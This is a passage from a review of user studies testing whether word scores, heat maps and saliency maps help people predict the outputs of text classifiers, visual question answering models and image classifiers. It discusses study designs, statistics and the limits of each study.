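$$\Delta s = \sum_{j \in E} w_j\,\Delta x_j$$

where $E$ is the set of words that the edit adds or removes. The other words in the review drop out.

Suppose a review has a sum of 1.0, so the model gives a 73% probability that it is fake, and "my" contributes 0.6 of that sum. If a worker removes "my", the sum falls to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. To lower the probability, the worker needs to know only that "my" counts towards "fake". Knowing this would not have been enough to predict the original output, because other words might have outweighed "my".

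Arora and colleagues chose the editing task because they considered predictions too crude a measure to detect partial knowledge of a classifier. They argue that people may recognise a few of its associations without understanding how all the factors combine. They recommend editing tasks for future experiments because editing revealed differences between explanations that looked equally useless in the prediction test.

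This is a good argument for including an editing task, but it doesn't justify treating success at editing as a substitute for prediction. Workers knew the original output before editing, and the confidence display showed them at once whether a change worked. They could keep adding words from the list until the classification flipped, without understanding why BERT had classified the original review as it did. Knowing which words change the output is useful to someone looking for a classifier's weak points, but it would be little help to a website moderator who needs to anticipate which reviews the classifier will reject.

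The task resembles the counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, but their version has no live display to correct a wrong guess. A worker's first edit to a review comes before any feedback on that review, so it would be a closer test of what the worker had already learned.

### Later tests on text

Later experiments with people do not overturn these results. Some reported accuracies above 90% but had no baseline without explanations, and those that included one found no clear gain from word scores.

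In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chat tool that answers questions about a classifier using various kinds of explanation, including word scores from integrated gradients. Six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, used it to predict the outputs of three classifiers. One identified offensive tweets, one answered yes/no questions about a passage, and one sorted remarks in a conversation by their purpose. Each person worked on nine texts, received explanations one at a time in random order, and could guess after any of them. When the explanations they had used included word scores, people were right 91.43% of the time, which corresponds to 32 of 35 answers.

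That figure shows very little about word scores. People could see the scores while they guessed, and the scores could reveal the output, for instance by highlighting insults in a tweet. People also viewed nearly four explanations on average before guessing, and their answer counted towards the accuracy of each explanation they had viewed. The tool can list the words with the highest scores across a whole dataset, much like the list in the hotel experiment, but the prediction test did not include this feature.

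*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of presenting integrated gradients for BERT classifiers of film reviews and news articles. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw the scores as a heat map, as extracted words, or as sentences written from a template or by the language model GPT-3.5. They predicted the classifier's output correctly about 91% of the time with the heat map and did best with GPT-3.5's sentences. Here too, people could see the explanation while predicting, and there was no test with the text alone.

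GPT-3.5's sentences may also misrepresent the scores, because the model had the whole text and could use common sense to explain the output. For one business article, it described "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. Feldhus and colleagues removed class names and close synonyms from its answers, but a summary of a business article will still suggest the class "business".

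The largest of the later experiments hid the text and showed only the highest-scoring words, as Treviso and Martins had done. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, recruited 800 workers to guess the class of film reviews and news articles from 5 to 40 words. In the main test, BERT had classified every text correctly, so its output matched the true class. On a weighted average across word counts, integrated gradients scored about 82% for both kinds of text. LIME scored 39.0% for film reviews and 62.9% for news, slightly below randomly chosen words (42.9% and 64.1%).

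This agrees with the hotel experiment, where integrated gradients helped people edit BERT's input and LIME did not. It contrasts with Nguyen's results, in which LIME's words conveyed a small network's output well. Lu and colleagues used default software settings, and Nguyen had found that LIME improved with more altered copies of the text, so a different setting might have given a better result. Their test also measures how clearly a few words suggest a class, not whether people can predict BERT's output for another text.

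The later study most similar to the hotel experiment is by Schoenegger and colleagues, who tested explanations of detectors of machine-written text. These detectors also rely on clues unfamiliar to most people. To give the explanations a better chance of helping, they paired each explained document with a test document that had similar high-scoring words or met the same Anchors rule. Even so, no method clearly improved people's predictions. Accuracy fell after LIME explanations for all three detectors, by 7 to 11 points, but each figure comes from only about four people and none is significant on its own.

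People's own knowledge matters more when the subject is familiar. In the chocolate-bar experiment by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues, the SHAP group predicted 72.4% of the outputs correctly before seeing any explanation, which left less room for the SHAP scores to improve their accuracy. Participants also ranked SHAP last for usefulness, behind frequent words and GPT-3's written explanations.

More recent work has moved away from word scores or from human participants. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a text classifier that groups words into concepts and bases its output only on how strongly each concept is present. They report that people understood its highlighted concepts better than those from earlier methods. This may be a promising classifier design, but it does not show that word scores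 help with an ordinary classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that human studies are hard to scale and that researchers now often use language models instead. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an automated agent instead of people to compare ways of explaining input features.

Hong and Roth tested people in 2026, but with explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers to yes/no questions. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference of 14 answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

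The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's answers well when its explanation included a general criterion that also applied to the altered question, and badly when it included a persuasive detail that did not determine the next answer. For example, one volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred from it how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

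## Heat maps for a model that answers questions about images

People can also learn about a model by watching what it does. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of learning with heat maps. In the study, 280 crowd workers tried to predict a model for visual question answering (VQA), which takes a picture and a question about it and gives a short answer. Workers who learned how the model had done on 50 pictures predicted it much better on 50 new ones. Adding heat maps did not significantly improve predictions.

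### One question and a hundred pictures

The model was a neural network that gives a probability to each of 1,000 possible answers. In one task, workers judged whether it would answer correctly. In the other, they picked its exact answer from a menu of all 1,000, which is forward simulation with far more options than the usual two classes. They did not see the model's answer before predicting, because anyone looking at the picture could have checked it. (*Believing without Seeing*, a study of newer models, avoided this problem by showing people the answer and hiding the picture (2025).)

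Each worker did one task, which paired a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", with 100 pictures. The study used seven questions and collected 28,000 responses. After each prediction on the first 50 pictures, workers in the feedback groups learned either whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody got feedback on the last 50.

For the first task, the researchers paired each question with pictures people had originally asked it about, and the model was right on 58% of them. For the exact-answer task, they paired the questions with random pictures. By an earlier estimate, about 79% of such pairs make no sense, as when the question is about an umbrella and the picture has none. The model still has to give an answer. These pairs have no true answer, so workers could not succeed on them by answering the question correctly themselves.

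Some workers also saw one of three explanations:

- An attention map coloured the picture and the words of the question by the weights that the network itself gives them while computing its answer.
- A Grad-CAM map showed the regions of the picture that supported the network's top answer.
- A bar chart showed the network's five highest probabilities, without the answers they belonged to.

One set of groups received feedback and saw explanations throughout. Another received feedback but saw explanations only in training, and a third set received no feedback and saw explanations only in the test.

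### Feedback helped and explanations did not

The table compares simple rules with workers who saw no explanations. The 75.75% is the accuracy without feedback plus the reported gain of 13.09 points.

| Predictions | Right or wrong (%) | Exact answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct", or always the model's most common answer | 58.29 | 13.4 |
| Always the model's most common answer to that question | – | 31.43 |
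| Workers without feedback | 62.66 | 21.27 |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75 | 51.11 |

Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's exact answers by 29.84 percentage points. About ten of these points could have come from learning the model's most common answer to the question, since always guessing that answer scores 31.43%. To gain the other 20, workers must also have learned something about which pictures get which answers.

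None of the explanations significantly changed these results, whether workers saw them in training, in the test or in both. This is especially discouraging because in two of the three arrangements workers didn't have to remember the maps, which were on the screen next to the picture in question. The map might even have given away the model's answer. If a picture contained a dog and a horse and the map highlighted the dog, a worker could have guessed that the model would answer "dog" to "What kind of animal is this?"

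The groups were small, however. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same gains from feedback and lists two workers per question in each condition, or 14 per condition. If workers' scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two groups of 14 would have a margin of error of about seven points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a five-point gain from a map, though it was very unlikely to miss an effect as large as that of feedback.

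### Patterns that examples reveal

The model was easy to learn about because many of its answers followed simple patterns. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) studied the same type of network in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*. In 49% of cases, the network gave the same answer to the first half of a question as to the whole question. For 42% of common questions, it gave the same answer for at least half the pictures. Repeating an answer was often correct because of how people had written the questions. For instance, they asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow, so a network could learn to answer "snow" without using the picture.

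The same thing happened with "Is it raining?". The model usually answered "no", and workers who got feedback soon noticed. With "What time is it?", they learned that the model gave answers like "daytime" instead of clock times, and one worker saw that it tended to answer "noon" or "morning" for pictures of food. When asked about the colour of the grass in pictures without grass, the model named the main colour of the scene, such as blue.

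Workers seem unlikely to learn any of this from a heat map. The map doesn't show the model's answer, so a worker who sees a highlighted patch of sky still has to guess that the model will call the grass blue. Attention weights also add up to the same total for every picture, so the map highlights something even when the picture has almost no effect on the answer. That is when the worker most needs to know that the question determines the answer. The maps over the question's words could have helped here, but they also don't show which answer the words lead to.

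According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), newer models that answer questions about images still tend to ignore the image, and some of their answers stay the same when it is completely blurred.

The format of the examples matters too. In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained 14 more workers on sets of 4 to 16 pictures that had all received the same answer. This made patterns easier to spot, and training accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 49.3% for single pictures. But when tested on single pictures, these workers reached only 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the ordinary feedback group. The researchers suspect that looking for what the pictures had in common kept workers from learning how individual pictures affected the answer.

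The experiment also favored feedback, because workers trained and tested on the same question. Seeing the model's answers about fifty pictures of umbrellas would not teach them how it counts people. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found that feedback can fail to help even when the task stays the same. They had 149 people predict whether a classifier would label pictures as baseball, in three rounds of 20, with feedback after every picture. People who got only feedback averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each round, so they would have done better by always assuming it was right.

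The baseball classifier had no bias towards one answer for participants to discover, and the researchers had picked many pictures that resembled pictures of the other class. From the second round on, another group saw the four pictures most similar to each test picture according to the classifier's own features. They reached 14.3 in the last round, better than with feedback alone but barely above 14. The similar pictures also confused some people about what they were looking at, and the group's own accuracy in judging whether a picture showed baseball fell from about 99% to about 93%.

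### What a network found in the maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict when the VQA model would fail. A network given features of the question and the picture was right 65% of the time, and replacing the picture's features with the Grad-CAM map raised this to 73.14%. If the test items were the same seven sets of 50 that workers saw, the difference is about 28 items out of 350. The maps apparently contained usable information about the model's failures.

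The bar charts, by contrast, contained very little information that workers could use. A network that received the five highest probabilities scored 61.43%, only three points more than always answering "correct". A network that received all 1,000 scored 81%, but nobody could read a chart of that size.

The networks learned from about 81,000 examples and the workers from 50, so the Grad-CAM result does not mean that workers missed eight points of easy gains. Workers may also have already known some of what the maps contained, since those with feedback and no map scored 75.75%, slightly more than the network with the maps. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

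### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), saliency maps made people worse at predicting which wrong label an image classifier had given. The classifier sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and was right about 79% of the time, but the experiments used only photographs it had mislabeled. Crowd workers saw a photograph and its correct label, were told that the classifier had got it wrong, and guessed which of five labels it had given. The other four labels were random categories.

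Workers in the explanation condition saw five maps at once. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. The other three came from a method that looks for the part of a picture that best preserves the classifier's output. These maps showed the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture and blacked out the rest.

In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without (p < .05). But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang corrected these problems in a second experiment, with 200 new photographs for both conditions and separate workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without (p < .01). They had also sorted the classifier's mistakes by their likely cause:

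| Likely cause of the mistake | Photographs | With maps (%) | Without maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles one from another category | 112 | 66 | 84 |
| The classifier relied on part of the object | 44 | 57 | 52 |
| The classifier labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| The classifier relied on the background | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67 | 77 |

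With maps, accuracy was 18 points lower both on lookalikes and where the classifier had relied on the background. People hardly need an explanation for lookalikes, because with four random alternatives, the category that looks most like the photograph is usually the answer. The five extra images may have distracted workers from this comparison. Accuracy was slightly higher with maps where the classifier had relied on part of an object or on another object, which are mistakes that a location can explain. These gains appeared in both experiments, but neither was significant.

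Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps may have interfered with one another, so the result does not show that a single map would do harm. They also suggest that the methods for making maps may work badly on images the classifier gets wrong.

### Maps that make people doubt the model

Another VQA experiment seems to contradict Chandrasekaran and colleagues. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) had 90 people predict whether a model would answer correctly and gave them feedback after every item. Five groups of 15 saw various explanations, including attention maps, and a control group saw none. Participants predicted more accurately with explanations, but the gain was significant only when the model was wrong.

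Differences in design could explain part of the disagreement. The questions changed from item to item, so feedback on one was less useful for another. The researchers left out yes/no and counting questions, which have the most predictable answers. Some groups also saw human-written descriptions of the picture. The statistics overstate the certainty of the result, because the test treated more than 10,000 predictions as independent although they came from only 90 people.

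Saliency maps also helped people predict a model's wrong answers in a larger experiment. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people which of two categories an image classifier would choose, and gave them no feedback. People mostly assumed that the classifier would agree with them. In the control group, 85.3% of predictions were correct when the classifier was right and only 32.5% when it was wrong. In a group that saw saliency maps and specially chosen example pictures, the figures were 78.9% and 44.0%. Across all the groups in the study, maps made predictions less accurate when the classifier was right and more accurate when it was wrong, while the examples did not have this double effect.

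The explanations made people more suspicious of the classifier, and whether that improves their accuracy depends on how often it is wrong. If $p$ is the share of items on which the classifier is right, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta = 11.4\,(1-p) - 6.4\,p$$

Yang and colleagues used twice as many wrong outputs as right ones, and overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. With equal numbers, the gain would be about 2.5 points. It would fall to zero if the classifier were right 64% of the time, and above that the explanations would lower accuracy. At 58%, the rate in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' first task, the same calculation gives a gain of about one point, which is too small for groups of 14 to detect. The models and tasks were different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the experimental results may be more consistent than the conclusions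 drawn from them.

It also partly explains why maps did not help Shen and Huang's workers, who already knew that the classifier was wrong and so had no use for more suspicion. Doubting the obvious category leads to the right answer when there are only two, but with five options or 1,000, a person also has to work out what the model mistook the picture for.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, tested attention maps for a newer VQA model and found no benefit. People predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 57.18% accuracy without maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map covered the relevant part of the picture. But the maps matched the places where people look about equally well for right answers (a rank correlation of 0.32) and wrong ones (0.31), so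 they were not a reliable reason to trust or doubt an answer. The model might highlight a dump truck and still call it a pickup. One of the workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study had also complained that the model could highlight the right spot and still give a wrong answer.

Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the model's failures and mapped the image regions behind those predictions. With these error maps and an improved attention map, accuracy rose to 60.00%. It rose from 49% to 60% when the model was wrong but fell from 64% to just under 60% when it was right, so much of the change again came from participants doubting the model more in general. A second version, with a different attention map, raised accuracy on wrong answers to 55% without lowering it on right ones.

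A more recent approach is to build a model whose answer can depend only on the region it highlights. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built such a model for questions about scanned documents. It draws a box on the page and answers from the contents of the box alone. In their study, 17 participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could recover correct answers from the explanations. But a well-placed box on a document contains the printed answer, so people can read the answer without knowing anything about the model.

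### Ranking what the model does well

In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), a second team led by Alipour asked people about the model's general abilities instead of single answers. The team tested two models on questions about actions, objects, attributes such as colour, and counting. Both models were best at actions and worst at counting. By contrast, people surveyed in the 2017 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues thought that a VQA model would often get counting questions right.

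Four groups of ten people each worked through 100 questions in person. All of them saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and two groups also saw attention maps. After every four questions, one of each type, they ranked the question types by how well the model had handled them. The table gives the correlation between their final rankings and the true order.

| Model | Answers only | Answers and attention maps |
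|---|---|---|
| Older network | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| Newer network, based on BERT | 0.611 | 0.921 |

For the older network, the difference is small and not significant (p = .07). Swapping two adjacent items in a correct ranking of four lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so both groups' rankings were roughly one swap from the correct order.

The difference for the newer network is large, partly because the control group did surprisingly badly. The true order was the same for both networks, but people who saw only answers ranked the newer one less accurately. With ten people in each group, that could be chance. The reported p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ is very small for groups of this size, so the test probably counted repeated rankings by the same person as separate evidence.

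The benefit, if real, is compatible with the 2018 experiment, in which maps failed to help workers predict single answers. Ranking four types of question requires much less knowledge than predicting a single answer. A person can learn from a series of maps that the model counts badly without being able to tell which pictures it will miscount or what number it will give.

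## Saliency maps for a classifier of cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to name the features an image classifier relied on and to predict its outputs. Saliency maps greatly changed which features people named, but raised their prediction scores by less than one correct answer out of 14.

### Fourteen photographs

The classifier was VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The researchers trained it further to recognise 20 kinds of object. A photograph can contain several objects, so the network gives each class its own score between 0 and 1 and reports the object if the score exceeds that class's threshold. The researchers wanted to see whether people could learn the network's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so they did not maximise its accuracy.

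They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. They had also tried LIME, but most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that followed the outlines of objects to maps made of patches. The version they used keeps evidence for and against a class separate as it works back through the network:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right) R_j$$

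Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the input it receives from neuron $i$ in the layer below, split into positive and negative parts. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, positive contributions get twice the weight of negative ones. In the map, red areas support the class and blue areas count against it. In one photograph of a train, the red areas follow the rails beneath it. In another photograph, where the network wrongly detected a train, they follow lines that look like rails.

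The participants all had a degree in computing or engineering. They saw seven test photographs for cats and seven for horses, and predicted for each one whether the network would report the animal. Each test photograph appeared below 12 examples from the training data, chosen because the network's internal features for them were similar to those for the test photograph. The network had correctly found the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Everyone saw the same photographs and outcomes.

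Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. Half of those with maps and half of those without saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores, which made four groups of 16. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so the maps could not reveal the answer. The design also avoids two problems with Hase and Bansal's forward test, because the examples stayed on the screen and separate groups worked with and without maps.

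### Less than one more correct answer

People with maps predicted an average of 60.7% of the outputs correctly (8.5 out of 14), compared with 55.1% (7.7 out of 14) for people without them (p = .045). The spread of the results implies a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the true gain could be between almost zero and 11 percentage points.

The class scores had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .169), and the maps worked about equally well with and without them. But people who saw the scores were about four points more accurate than those who did not, so the experiment does not show that maps are more useful than scores. Neither kind of information changed how confident people were (p = .770), and the typical participant was "slightly confident".

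People with saliency maps averaged 60.7% accuracy, less than the 71.4% they would have scored by always answering "recognised". For each animal, the researchers chose three photographs in which the network had found it, two in which it had missed it and two in which it had wrongly reported it. The network had therefore reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants did not know this proportion, so they could not be expected to use it. The rule of always answering "recognised" works only because the researchers left out true negatives, photographs where the animal was absent and the network correctly did not report it. With equal numbers of all four outcomes, the rule would score 50%.

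The lack of true negatives also made the test harder for participants who answered only according to whether they saw a cat or horse, because the network had misclassified every photograph without the animal. They would have scored 42.9%. Even participants without maps did better, so they must have learned something from the examples or allowed for the network's mistakes in some other way.

### The gain by type of output

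Across all four groups, people were right on 79.4% of true positives, where the network had found an animal that was there, but on only 46.9% of false positives and 36.7% of false negatives. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures in a passage about people who saw maps: 49.2% for false positives and 43.8% for false negatives.

The two sets of figures are consistent if the higher ones cover only the 32 people with maps. These people gave 128 answers about each kind of error, and 49.2% and 43.8% correspond to 63 and 56 correct answers. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the results for people without maps, and all the numbers match the published averages. The table shows the breakdown.

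| Network's output | Test photographs | Correct without maps (%) | Correct with maps (%) | Correct, everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 6 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| False positive | 4 | 44.5 | 49.2 | 46.9 |
| False negative | 4 | 29.7 | 43.8 | 36.7 |
| All | 14 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 |

The group with maps gave 25 more correct answers, 18 of them about false negatives. Maps made almost no difference to accuracy on true positives. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe accuracy on the network's errors as well below chance even with maps, but this does not hold for false positives, where accuracy was 49.2%, practically at chance.

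As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations were somewhat more suspicious of the classifier. Those with maps expected it to be right on about 65% of the photographs, and those without maps expected 70%. Unlike in that experiment, suspicion did not make people less accurate when the classifier was right, but the test had no true negatives and so could have missed part of the loss of accuracy.

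These results come from only four photographs of each kind of error, so one or two photographs could account for most of the gain. The researchers did not test significance separately for each type of output, because they had not fully balanced the order of the photographs and had no true negatives. The overall p-value accounts for variation among participants but not among photographs.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and counted this one among those in which maps helped. Of the 47 studies that had a comparison without maps, 55.3% reported a benefit in at least one result, 70.2% reported no effect in at least one, and 29.8% reported harm in at least one. When people had to judge what a model was doing, maps tended to help more if the model was wrong, which fits the breakdown in the table.

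### Two earlier attempts

The published experiment was the third in a series. The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), describes the other two, neither of which found a significant benefit from saliency maps.

In the first, 20 people could browse a large set of training photographs before predicting the network's output for ten new ones. They predicted correctly 67% of the time with maps and 65% without. Some participants ignored the maps, and everyone looked at different examples. One person could not work out why the network had missed certain horses and said "to me it seems very random".

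The second experiment used photographs of cats, horses, cars and buses. For each test photograph, the 64 participants saw a fixed set of 12 examples, chosen because the network's scores for them were similar. Participants were correct about 76% of the time on photographs with high scores and 54% on photographs with middling scores. On the middling ones, people with maps were correct roughly 50% of the time and people without them roughly 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

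The third experiment also used photographs with middling scores. Alqaraawi had found that high scores were easy to predict and scores close to the threshold almost impossible. The main changes were that the examples now looked like the test photograph, there were only two kinds of animal, and participants had to list features for every photograph, which probably made them study the maps more closely.

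Any of these changes might have made the maps useful, but the p-value of .045 in the last comparison is fairly weak evidence of even a small benefit. The series includes four comparisons of people with and without maps, counting high and middling scores separately. If maps had no effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 19% of the time.

### Features people noticed

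For each test photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. They also listed features they thought it ignored, but the researchers dropped this question because so many people misunderstood it.

Two researchers sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur, outline or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. The first group made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not (p < .01). With horses, for example, people who saw maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline much more often, and colour and background less often.

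This is a much larger effect than the gain in predictions, but it is not clear how much people had learned. The researchers counted whether a map could have highlighted a feature, not whether the network depended on it. Someone who wrote "ears" for every cat would get a perfect share even if the network did not use ears. The result shows that maps directed people's attention to parts of the animal, but it is weaker evidence that people correctly identified what the network used.

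The second experiment in the thesis also found that the maps changed the reasons people gave but hardly changed how often they predicted correctly. On photographs with high scores, people with maps mentioned a feature of this kind in 101 of their 151 correct answers, compared with 59 of 143 for people without maps.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of map on 166 graduates in information technology. Participants saw three photographs from one image class with their maps, then judged which of six other photographs the network ResNet50 would classify correctly. They were wrong about 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME. The experiment had no group without maps, so it could not test whether the maps helped.

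Kares and colleagues also counted the features that participants thought the network relied on. People who saw maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to trace edges, named more features than people who saw LIME's maps, but their predictions were not significantly better. The researchers left the counts out of their main results because noticing more features does not necessarily mean understanding the model better.

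### Evidence that is absent

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing features did not lead to good predictions. One is that a map can highlight only what is in the photograph. When the network missed a horse, the map usually highlighted very little, and participants could not tell which features the network would have needed to recognise it.

People can sometimes work this out from the other examples. In the second experiment, one test photograph showed a horse whose legs were hidden. Maps of other horses had highlighted the legs, and 12 participants with maps correctly predicted that the network would miss this horse because its legs were hidden. Some people without maps cited the horse's face and wrongly predicted that the network would recognise it. Comparisons like this might explain why most of the gain in the published experiment came from false negatives, even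 though the maps of missed animals were the least informative.

An absence is harder to infer when the network treats the absence itself as evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues show in *What is Missing?* (2026) that image classifiers do this, especially when classes look alike. A network can become more confident that a dog is an Irish setter because it detects no snout typical of another breed.

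Suppose a network lowers its "Irish setter" score by 0.4 whenever it detects a spaniel's snout. A photograph of a setter alone contains no such snout, so the saliency map has no snout to highlight. The map could be identical to that of a network without this rule, although the two networks would score a photograph containing both dogs very differently.

Hesse and colleagues propose making maps for one class from photographs of other classes. A map for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel would mark the snout as evidence against the class. This adds the missing information, but people would have to study more maps and combine what they learned from them, which was already difficult with 12 examples.

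### Light and contrast

Saliency maps also have no good way to show properties of the whole image. If a photograph is too dark, every pixel is affected, so the effect can't be attributed to a single region. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may even make people forget such properties, since participants who saw maps mentioned colour and image quality less often.

In the second experiment, for example, one photograph showed a bus against a black background. A participant without maps expected the network to recognise the bus from the side view and the wheels, but the network missed it. Alqaraawi points out that the wheels hardly stood out from the background, so a person could infer that they were there but the network probably could not.

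However, the researchers did not test how much lighting or contrast affected this network. If it classified dark photographs well, people with maps were right to pay less attention to brightness. People tend to assume that a model sees as they do, so they often blame poor lighting, which makes a picture hard for them to see. The researchers could have brightened or darkened the test photographs and recorded the network's scores to find out whether the maps distracted people from a factor that affected its output or from an irrelevant one.

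### How much a feature counts

Saliency maps are often said to show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Even a participant who knew both would still need to know how much each feature counts. For example, a participant may correctly learn that the network responds to horses' legs and still not know what happens when tall grass hides them. The score might fall by 0.1 and stay above the threshold, or fall by 0.6 to far below it. The effect may also depend on what else is visible.

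Alqaraawi tested this directly in a later experiment, in which 144 people saw a map of the test photograph itself. Six groups each saw a different kind of map. One kind showed only the edges in the photograph and contained no information about the network.

Participants had to say which part of the animal would lower the network's score most if covered. Layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation helped no more than the edge drawing. The only maps that clearly helped came from a version of occlusion that covers one body part at a time. This is not surprising, because those maps show how much covering each part lowers the score.

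In some photographs, covering a highlighted part such as a cat's eyes did not change the network's output, because the rest of the cat was enough for the network to classify it. Participants with various kinds of map noticed that the map marked the part as important and wrongly predicted that covering it would lower the score.

The same experiment asked people to choose which of five levels the network's score fell into, first without a map and then with one. Average accuracy rose from 17% to about 30%, compared with 20% for random guessing. But accuracy also rose significantly for people who saw only the edge drawing, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try at the same question.

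Layer-wise relevance propagation was among the best methods on this task, probably because its maps reveal the score. The relevance in the map adds up to the network's output, so a strongly red map suggests a high score. In the experiment with cats and horses, participants had no map of the test photograph, so they could not use this shortcut. They had to estimate how much the visible legs, ears and fur would count.

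## Saliency maps for wolves, leaves and foxes

In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, saliency maps helped participants get, on average, less than one more answer right out of 14. Colin and colleagues found much larger gains in an experiment published in 2022, but only for some classifiers. The best maps raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points for a classifier that used the background to tell wolves from huskies, and by almost ten points for a classifier of leaves, but no map helped for a classifier of foxes.

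### Five images to study, seven to predict

The experiment started with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Everyone did a practice session and a quiz, and Colin and colleagues excluded those who failed either. They also put one of the training images in each later test, with its answer still on the screen, and excluded people who got it wrong. That left 723 people, about 240 for each classifier.

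Each person worked with one classifier and belonged to one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw maps from a different method: the plain gradient (which the researchers call Saliency), the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion. A seventh group saw no maps. The eighth saw control maps, which mark whatever catches the eye in a photograph and contain no information about the classifier. If the control maps had also helped, the real ones might have worked only by making people look more closely.

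In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. While predicting, they could look back at the five images from that round.

As in the cat and horse experiment, the maps could not reveal the answers. Participants also never saw the true labels or answered the same question twice, which addressed the researchers' objections to Hase and Bansal's design.

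### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of a map as a ratio. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for an image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them, then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

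The overall Utility score is people's average accuracy over the three rounds with maps, divided by the average accuracy without them. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. On the wolf task, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the outputs correctly, an average of 82.5%. People without maps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% correctly, an average of 61.6%. Dividing 82.5 by 61.6 gives a Utility of 1.34.

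Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they depend on how accurate people are without maps. A gain of five percentage points gives a score of 1.10 if people start at 50%, but only 1.06 if they start at 80%. The highest possible score was 1.62 for the wolves and 1.33 for the leaves, because people without maps were more accurate on the leaves than on the wolves. The table therefore also gives average accuracy, calculated from the results for the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without maps.

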